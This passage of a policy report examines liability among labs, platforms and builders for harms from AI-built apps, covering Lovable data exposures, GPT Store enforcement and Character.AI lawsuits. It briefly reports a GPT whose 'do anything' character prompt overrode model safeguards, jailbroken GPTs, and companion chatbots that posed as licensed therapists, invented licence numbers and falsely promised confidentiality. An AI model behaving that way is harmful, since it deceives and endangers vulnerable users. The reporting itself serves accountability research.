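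Lovable disputed the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Its terms of service do put that responsibility on the customer. But in a typical Lovable project, the customer asks for an app and Lovable's system writes the code that sets up the database. A person who chose Lovable because they can't program is unlikely to notice that a database rule is missing. The customer does know which data should be private, and Lovable may not. A dog groomer, for example, wants strangers to see the price list but not the appointment book. It therefore makes sense for Lovable to keep every table closed until the customer opens it.

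The problem persisted in autumn 2026. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on an analysis by the Hamburg security company Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt. They found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive, covering December 2025 to September 2026, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase.

| Finding | Number | Share of the projects that used Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| Sent database records to a visitor who had not signed in | 24,664 | 71% |
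| Included email addresses in those records | 7,403 | 21% |

The 71% is not a rate of leaks, because most public websites are supposed to show visitors something from a database, such as products or opening hours, and some email addresses are posted so that customers can write to them. Other exposures were plainly mistakes. One forum revealed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages, and the analysis also found passport data. If the cousin had asked Lovable to save people's conversations with Sam, a missing rule could have made the girl's messages about not eating public.

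The fault extends beyond Lovable. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, the security company UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, equal to about 5% of the websites. Of those databases, 9,104 contained personal data. UpGuard looked for a table of users on each site, so it would have missed apps that kept personal data under another name.

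On 30 October 2026, Supabase stopped making new tables available through its standard connection by default, as Abbi Labs also notes. This change takes little effort and reaches every new app on the service, whichever lab's model wrote it and whichever platform hosts it. But apps still need access to their data, and an AI assistant may grant that access without adding rules about who can see which records. Tables created before the change also keep their old settings.

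### Apps that anyone could open

RedAccess, the company that found the phishing sites in May 2026, was mainly trying to learn what employees were building with AI tools without their employers' knowledge. It found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and told Axios that about 5,000 of them (about 1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data.

WIRED described the same research differently. According to PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, WIRED reported that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no security and that close to 2,000 of those exposed private data. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes WIRED as saying that some of the apps asked visitors to sign in but accepted any email address. The number of harmful exposures may therefore be less than half the figure Axios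 reported.

The individual cases are better established, because Axios opened several of the apps itself. One showed unredacted conversations between a British cabinet supplier and its customers. RedAccess also reported finding conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, and a school's lesson recordings and pupil data. Some of the apps Axios had seen were no longer public when it published its story.

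The platforms objected to how RedAccess behaved. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said RedAccess had given the company only 24 hours' notice. Lovable and Wix, which owns Base44, complained that they had not received the apps' addresses. Their complaint is fair, because a platform needs to know which apps are affected before it can warn their builders. But the platforms host these apps and know which ones are public, so they could have run a similar search themselves.

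Masad and Wix also argued that a public app is not a security flaw, since users choose whether to make an app public. Wix said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. But RedAccess said that some of the tools made apps public by default. If so, the argument doesn't apply to people who never opened the settings menu, because they didn't make a choice. Dor Zvi, who runs RedAccess, said his mother builds things with Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about access rights.

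In many of these cases the employer was a fourth party that could have acted. A hospital or bank that gives its staff an approved tool can block outsiders from opening what they make. Lovable has prevented its enterprise customers from creating public projects since May 2025. But an employer can only do this for accounts it knows about, and RedAccess was studying accounts that employers didn't know about.

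### Lovable's own access flaw

In April 2026, a researcher known online as weezerOSINT showed that people with a free Lovable account could read the source code of other users' projects and the chats used to build them. The OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an automatically written entry in its record of AI incidents, reports that the flaw affected thousands of projects and exposed data including customer records.

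According to Lovable's explanation, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*, the company wanted newcomers to browse other people's work for ideas, so making a project "public" originally let others see both its code and the chat used to build it. This openness made remixing easy, but many users thought "public" meant only that others could see the finished app. People on the free plan couldn't make a project private until May 2025.

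| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lovable lets free users make projects private |
| December 2025 | Lovable makes new projects private by default; it also blocks access to conversations in public projects, on a date it does not give |
| February 2026 | Lovable accidentally restores that access while reorganising its permissions |
| 3 March 2026 | The researcher says he files a first report through HackerOne, which handles such reports for Lovable |
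| 20 April 2026 | The exposure becomes public; Lovable closes access to the conversations |

In its first statement, Lovable denied a data breach and described visible code as intentional. It then blamed its documentation, then HackerOne, before apologising, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Lovable says HackerOne's staff closed the reports because they believed that public conversations were intended.

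The researcher gave a different account. According to The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*, he said Lovable had accepted his March report for action and then protected new projects but not existing ones. He tested two projects by the same developer. Lovable refused him access to the one created in April 2026 but gave him all the code of an older one that its owner had edited ten days earlier. The two accounts may concern different reports, but either way, a warning had reached Lovable or its contractor 48 days before the company fixed the problem.

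No lab could have prevented this, because the fault was in Lovable's own permissions. Builders could have reduced the damage. The Next Web reports that some of the exposed code contained database credentials, which a stranger could use to reach the records of an app's customers. An experienced programmer keeps such secrets out of the code, but someone who builds by chatting with an AI depends on the AI to do so, and may also have pasted a password into the chat because it seemed private.

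### What each party knew and could have done

Lovable is the platform in the table except where it names another company. The costs are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Case | Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | Lab | The requests, but not the emails or victims | Trained its model to refuse imitation sign-in pages; required platforms to scan sites | Some refusals of honest design work |
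| | Platform | Every site in full; Guardio's warning from April 2025 | Scanned sites before publishing; blocked remixes of malicious projects | Staff to review flagged sites |
| | Builder | Everything | Not built the site | None |
| Open databases, including Moltbook | Lab | Any database code that its model wrote | Trained its model to add access rules every time | Low, and shared across many platforms |
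| | Platform (Lovable or Supabase) | That many builders left databases open, by May 2025 in Lovable's case | Kept tables closed by default; tested each app as a stranger would | Low; some apps fail until the builder opens a table |
| | Builder | Which data was private, but often not that strangers could read it | Asked an expert to check before inviting the public | A fee, or a few hours |
| Apps left public | Lab | Nothing about who could open the finished app | Trained its model to ask who should have access | Low, but easy for a platform to override |
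| | Platform (Lovable, Replit, Base44 or Netlify) | Which apps were public | Made apps private by default; warned owners whose apps held personal data | Low; one extra click for people who want a public app |
| | Builder | That the material was confidential | Changed the setting | A minute, if they knew about it |
| Lovable's access flaw | Lab | Nothing | Nothing about the flaw; trained its model to keep credentials out of code | Low |
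| | Platform | The February change; a report by 3 March 2026, on the researcher's account | Tested permissions after the change; acted on the report | Some staff time |
| | Builder | Nothing about the flaw | Made the project private; kept passwords out of it | None after May 2025; a paid plan before that |

The criminals behind the phishing sites deserve nearly all the blame, but a rule aimed at builders is unlikely to deter them, just as it was unlikely to deter the dating studio that Anthropic banned. The platform therefore has to be mainly responsible for preventing misuse, with the lab as a backup.

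In the careless cases, the builder would usually have been glad to prevent the harm. The hospital employee, for example, did not want strangers to read patients' conversations. A legal threat would make such a person more anxious without telling them that a setting exists, but a warning on the publish button would tell them when they need to know. The cheapest-cost-avoider test again points to platforms, because they can write that warning once for everyone. For the open databases, the lab is arguably next, since a model that always adds access rules would protect apps on every platform that uses it.

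A platform can still argue that it doesn't know what its customers intend, since it can't tell from a list of names whether a sports club published it on purpose or by accident. Hosting law generally doesn't require the platform to inspect everything it stores, and many builders would object if it read their customers' data to find out. It can avoid most of this difficulty by asking the builder. Before an app is published, Lovable could show the builder what a stranger would see, such as the first few rows of each open table, and ask whether that is right. A builder who sees a list of patients' names and approves it has much less excuse than one who was never shown it.

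Old apps are harder to protect. Supabase's new default leaves existing tables as they were, and the researcher found that Lovable had protected new projects before old ones. A builder who made a booking page in 2025 may have forgotten about it while customers still enter their addresses. A lab can't change the finished code, but the platform can email the builder and close the table if nobody answers.

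## Whether the rules are enforced

Labs and platforms have done most of the enforcement against builders, and they can delete an app or close an account without going to court. Regulators, state governments and bereaved families have instead pursued the labs and platforms, even though these companies' contracts make the builder responsible.

### The GPT Store's first weeks

OpenAI opened the GPT Store on 10 January 2024 with a ban on GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Six days later, Rizwan (2024), in *OpenAI's Rules Breached*, reported that a search for "girlfriend" returned at least eight such GPTs, including "Judy" and "Bossy girlfriend". OpenAI said it used automated systems, human reviewers and user reports to assess GPTs, but these were listed even though their purpose was clear from their names.

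Some of the store's most popular GPTs also seemed to break its rules. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* describes a survey by the news site TechCrunch, which found Humanizer Pro ranked second in the Writing category. It offered to rewrite text so that AI detectors wouldn't recognise it, which may have violated OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty. TechCrunch also found GPTs that got around ChatGPT's safeguards, though these later stopped working.

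OpenAI acted faster against a political chatbot. In the same month it suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built Dean.Bot for a group supporting the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The bot imitated Phillips, and OpenAI's rules forbade both political campaigning and imitating people without their consent. OpenAI could have suspended the makers of the girlfriend GPTs just as easily, since each had an OpenAI account. It probably acted faster against Dean.Bot because an imitation candidate in an election year attracts much more attention.

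### How GPTracker searched the store

The most detailed public evidence on OpenAI's enforcement comes from outside the company. *GPTRACKER*, a study by Shen, Shen and colleagues, tracked the GPT Store from 26 March to 23 October 2024. The store's home page showed only about 200 GPTs, so the researchers wrote software that searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and saved the results. They ran the searches every two weeks, 16 times in all. When a GPT dropped out of the results, the software visited its page to check whether it still opened. The collection grew from 511,479 to 755,297 GPTs.

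The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to find GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules. The model scored each GPT on 11 kinds of forbidden use, such as fraud, malware and pornography, based on the GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions. The researchers ran the scoring three times and averaged the results.

To choose a cutoff above which a GPT would count as suspicious, two of the researchers labelled a sample of 459 GPTs by hand. They found that 0.70 worked best. At that cutoff, 74% of the GPTs that the model flagged in the sample broke a rule, and the model caught 83% of the sample's rule-breaking GPTs.

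In the full collection, 3,166 GPTs passed the cutoff. Two researchers read all the listings for these GPTs and kept only the 2,051 that both considered misused, dropping more than a third of those the model had flagged.

The 2,051 misused GPTs are about one in 370 of those collected. This rate is far below the failure rates in the studies that tried to make GPTs misbehave, because Shen and colleagues counted only GPTs advertised for a forbidden use.

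Their figure is also a minimum. Reading an app's listing can't reveal a purpose that its builder has hidden. The researchers left out legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's rules on these had become unclear. They also had no category for romantic companions, so a girlfriend GPT counted as a violation only if it broke another rule, such as the one on pornography.

### What the misused GPTs did

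The largest group, with 710 GPTs, involved illegal activity. Another 544 involved fraud, and 338 involved economic harm, which included many betting tools. Some GPTs belonged to more than one group. The fraud group included many tools for getting AI-written text past detectors, so a lot of it was probably cheating on essays rather than stealing money. The most popular misused GPT was one of these tools, with about 300,000 conversations and a rank of 18th in the store's Writing category.

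The researchers sent each of the 1,314 misused GPTs that had suggested opening questions its own questions. GPTs that used no tools answered 46% of the questions in the hate speech category and 84% in the malware category. One GPT answered a question about crossing borders without legal permission, which GPT-4o refused when the researchers asked it directly. The builder had told the model to play a character that would do anything, and this instruction overrode the model's safeguard.

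GPTs that used an outside service answered every question about illegal activity, while those without tools answered 77%. This difference is based on very few cases, because only 49 of the 4,579 test conversations across all the groups relied on an outside service alone.

Most of the builders (92%) had made only one misused GPT, so they did not look like organised offenders. But one account made 97 in four hours, all for getting past AI detectors. OpenAI could have noticed that pattern without reading any conversations.

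### How quickly OpenAI removed them

On 11 September 2024, the researchers sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs. By 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, and more disappeared over the following weeks. The researchers counted a GPT as removed when its page stopped opening, so a few builders may have taken down their own. But the timing suggests OpenAI removed most of them because the researchers had reported them.

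OpenAI took two weeks to act on the researchers' long list of misused GPTs, which is reasonable, but that doesn't show how well it finds such GPTs by itself. According to Shen and colleagues, many had been in the store for months. Removals of misused GPTs had stayed roughly steady until the researchers sent their list, then jumped to the highest level in the study. Using one of OpenAI's cheaper models, the four researchers had found hundreds of GPTs that OpenAI's review had missed or left alone. They reported another 247 on 12 November and were still waiting for an answer when they submitted their paper two days later.

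Of the 1,634 builders, five made a new misused GPT after losing an earlier one. One builder's "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" disappeared around the end of July, and on 3 August the same builder created "Vortex GPT". The researchers could recognise returning builders only by their accounts, so they would have missed anyone who opened a new account.

Other builders avoided detection by making their listings look harmless. The researchers used VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security companies, to check the web addresses that builders displayed. They treated an address as malicious if at least four companies flagged it. They found 50 such addresses on 446 GPTs, most of which looked like ordinary services. Three builders displayed an address that seemed safe but sent visitors to a malicious one.

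One builder made 80 GPTs, including a logo designer and a news assistant, that displayed a link to a suspected malware site. People had used the GPTs connected with that site 139,435 times, though many of them may never have clicked the link. OpenAI could have checked the site too. Builders had to prove they owned a web address before displaying it, so OpenAI had the addresses and knew which accounts they belonged to.

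Shen and colleagues recommend that platforms scan these addresses, keep track of builders who repeatedly break the rules, and test suspicious GPTs with forbidden questions. If a GPT gives more harmful answers than the model it is built on, its builder may have designed it for misuse. The same comparison would show whether the cousin's changes made Sam more dangerous, and a platform could run it before a researcher or parent complains.

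### What the labs publish about removals

OpenAI also removed some GPTs after Rodriguez and colleagues published their study of 782 GPTs, according to the OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*. This automatically written summary does not include the number removed.

OpenAI's reports on misuse cover selected cases. They don't show how many custom GPTs it has removed, which rules those GPTs broke, or how long people had been using them. Shen and colleagues called for regular safety reports on the GPT Store, which would help users recognise risks such as phishing and help researchers develop better ways to detect misuse.

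Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what share of GPT removals began with the company's own checks. That figure would show how much the store's safety depends on outside researchers, who have no duty to look for bad GPTs. They would be a helpful extra if OpenAI found 900 of every 1,000 bad GPTs itself, but the store's safety would depend on them if it found only 100.

Builders whose GPTs are removed by mistake have no way of knowing how often OpenAI restores such apps on appeal.

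### The Garcia case

The best-known court cases involve Character.AI, which was both a lab that trained its own models and a platform where people made characters and talked to them. Users made most of the characters, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that long, intimate conversations with its chatbots had led to his suicide. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both men, but she did not sue anyone for making a character.

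In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that the claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability survived. The judge dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. At this early stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether anyone was at fault.

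The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction matters for characters that users make. A platform can attribute a character's personality to the user who wrote it, but the platform itself decides how to check users' ages and what the app does when a child mentions suicide.

The part of the ruling about Google has the widest implications for labs. Conway let Garcia argue that Google was a "component part manufacturer", meaning a company that supplies part of a defective product. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Garcia alleged that people at Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and that Google had helped to integrate its models into the app. Google objected that she had not identified any Google component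 in the app. The judge pointed to Garcia's allegations that Google had contributed technology and provided computing infrastructure essential to the app, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*

Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the decision (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). It said that it and Character.AI were entirely separate companies and that it had not designed or managed the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the decision historic.

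Garcia alleged a much closer relationship than a lab would have with the cousin, who would only open an account and receive a key. The case is therefore weak support for the idea that any lab that rents out a model could be sued for any app that uses it. A lab that helps a large customer fit its model into a companion app would have more reason to worry.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and the court dismissed the suit but gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement also included the founders, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies were also settling with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle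 suits involving teen suicide* (2026).

A settlement can compensate a family without years of litigation. But because these cases settled, no court decided whether the app's design caused Sewell's death or whether Google was a component manufacturer. The next family to sue a lab can still cite an encouraging early ruling.

### "Therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta AI Studio

In June 2025, a group of organisations filed a complaint about characters on Character.AI and on Meta's AI Studio, a similar service for making chatbots. They sent the complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states and Washington, DC.

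The Consumer Federation of America accused Character.AI and Meta of enabling characters to pose as licensed therapists, give invented licence numbers and falsely promise confidentiality. One Character.AI character, "Therapist: I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy), had exchanged 46 million messages, according to TechSpot. A therapy chatbot on Meta's service had 2 million interactions.

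As with the girlfriend GPTs, the title made the problem obvious, and the message counts showed each company which characters to check first.

Pennsylvania's Department of State later sued Character.AI over a similar complaint, after investigating characters that claimed to be doctors (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*). Michigan Public (2026) described one of them, "Emilie", whose listing read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient". According to the lawsuit, when an investigator told Emilie they felt sad and empty, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It also said that judging whether medication might help was "within my remit as a Doctor", claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number.

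The state asked for a court order to stop this conduct across the service. It noted that users can create characters that present themselves as professionals, but it sued only the company.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids unlicensed people and organisations to present themselves as medical professionals. To win, the state presumably has to persuade the court that the chatbot's claims count as the company's. The law would be even harder to use against a character's maker. Someone who writes "Doctor of psychiatry" in a character's description has not personally posed as a doctor to a patient, and may have meant the character for a story. The maker also doesn't choose the chatbot's words when it later invents a degree or a licence number.

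### State attorneys general and the FTC

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the day after a court filing announced the Garcia settlement. It was the first state to bring a case over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month before the lawsuit, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies to demand stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions.

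In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General accuses the company of exposing children to sexual content and encouraging suicide and self-harm. The suit acknowledges that both the company and its users make characters, but treats all the characters as part of one dangerous product. Its main complaints concern things no individual user controlled, such as weak age checks, inadequate filtering and a lack of parental controls.

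Kentucky also sued Shazeer and De Freitas personally. It alleges that they wrote much of the model's code, directed the company's conduct, and knew from their work at Google that a chatbot like this could manipulate people. It quotes Shazeer saying in a 2023 podcast that the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". So individuals can be sued over user-made characters, although these two ran the company.

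Character.AI had already barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, starting in November 2025, but Kentucky says children could still get in by giving a false date of birth. Meta has also stopped minors from using its AI characters, and lawyers expect more state lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

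The Kentucky complaint also describes a dispute that ended sooner. In 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots based on Disney characters, saying that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative. Character.AI said it had removed them, so Disney did not need to pursue each fan who had made one. Disney's demand was probably easier to enforce than a parent's complaint about a chatbot's behaviour because Disney owned the characters.

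In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company, to explain how they run companion chatbots. Among other things, it asked how they develop and approve characters. The FTC was gathering information and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation concerns the labs' own conduct, but it could affect builders if the labs change their models or tighten their terms in response.

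### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Harrison Dupré reported that the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue.

Character.ai announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, bid over $32 million for the consumer service, including its brand, apps and AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

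The two bids total a little over $52 million, from which the company has to pay its creditors. This weakens the argument that platforms can afford to compensate the people they harm, because a platform can run out of money just as the claims arrive. Bankruptcy also generally pauses private lawsuits. States can usually continue cases that protect public safety, but they can't simply collect a financial penalty ahead of other creditors. Families who could also make a claim against Google were in a stronger position.

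Character.AI's bankruptcy also created a new risk, because the company's assets included people's private conversations. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, DC, opposed the proposed terms for selling this data. They said the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. People had told the characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The states warned that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to delete data when users asked.

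At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to examine the sale's effects on privacy. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) called on the court to go further and pause the sale of the data and models until it knew whether the company had been entitled to collect the data used to build the models.

The terms announced in December exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. Character.AI also denied that it was selling to a data buyer, and said the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep their characters and chat histories. That answers part of the states' objection, but if Kentucky is right that children used false birthdays to get in, the company may have recorded some of them as adults, and their conversations could go to the buyer along with those of adult users.

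Jones quotes a therapist character that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The character's maker couldn't keep that promise, because Character.AI stored the conversations. The maker also couldn't stop the company from selling them. Only the company, the buyer and the court could decide what happened to the conversations.

### Has anyone pursued a hobbyist?

There seems to be no public case of a hobbyist facing court or regulatory action over a chatbot built on someone else's platform. The closest is the Shanghai prosecution of two developers that Lin and colleagues describe, but those developers had their own app and deliberately rewrote its system prompt for profit.

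Hobbyists may still face consequences that the public doesn't see. Labs and platforms close accounts without announcing it, and a private settlement may leave no public record. Lovable or OpenAI could also try to make a builder cover its losses under an indemnity, though no public example seems to exist.

Finding the builder would often be possible. Shen and colleagues found that 127 of the 1,634 builders of misused GPTs (7.8%) had linked a LinkedIn account to their profile, a slightly higher share than among other builders. The platform also has account details that the public can't see.

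Plaintiffs and regulators have better reasons to pursue the company than the person who made a character. A court order against Character.AI can change how every character responds to a child in distress, while an order against one maker would affect only that maker's character and not any copies of it. The company also has the conversations, which a family needs as evidence, and it usually has more money. A jury might also hesitate to blame a teenager who made a character for fun and never saw its conversations with other people.

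In these cases, families and states sued whoever ran the service on which people talked to the chatbot. That suggests the girl's parents would sue Character.AI if the cousin had made Sam there. If Sam is an independent website, the cousin runs the service and is much more exposed to a lawsuit. The parents might still prefer to sue the lab, but they would have to show that its connection to Sam went beyond issuing the cousin a key and sending a monthly bill.

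The table below is current as of 6 December 2026. It includes the labs' bans on the dating studio and the operators of the fake escort service Klub Romantis, because both groups had built apps on the labs' models.

| Action | Who had to answer | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suspension over Dean.Bot, January 2024 | Delphi | Builder (a company) | Lost its OpenAI account |
| OpenAI's removals after the GPTracker report, September 2024 | Makers of 1,804 reported GPTs | Builders | 1,316 GPTs gone within two weeks; at least five builders in the wider study made new ones after a removal |
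| OpenAI's removals after the 782-GPT study | Makers of some of the GPTs | Builders | Number not published |
| Labs' bans on the dating studio and Klub Romantis, reported in 2026 | The operators | Builders (organised groups) | Lost their accounts |
| Shanghai prosecution | Two developers of a companion app | Builders (commercial) | Prison |
| Garcia lawsuit, October 2024 | Character.AI, its founders and Google | Lab and platform; alleged supplier of the technology | Most claims survived in May 2025; settlement in January 2026 |
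| Families' lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas | Character.AI and Google | The same | Settlement in January 2026 |
| Complaint over "therapist" characters, June 2025 | Character.AI and Meta | Labs and platforms | Asked regulators to investigate; Pennsylvania later sued Character.AI over similar conduct |
| FTC orders on companion chatbots, September 2025 | Seven companies | Labs and platforms | Companies had to supply information; no finding of fault |
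| Kentucky lawsuit, January 2026 | Character.AI and its founders | Lab and platform | No judgment reported |
| Pennsylvania lawsuit, May 2026 | Character.AI | Lab and platform | State sought an injunction; no judgment reported |
| FTC subpoenas, confirmed October 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Labs | Investigation continues |
| States' objections to the sale of user data, November 2026 | Character.AI | Lab and platform | Court ordered a privacy ombudsman; sale terms exclude under-18s' accounts; court hearing due on 7 and 8 December |
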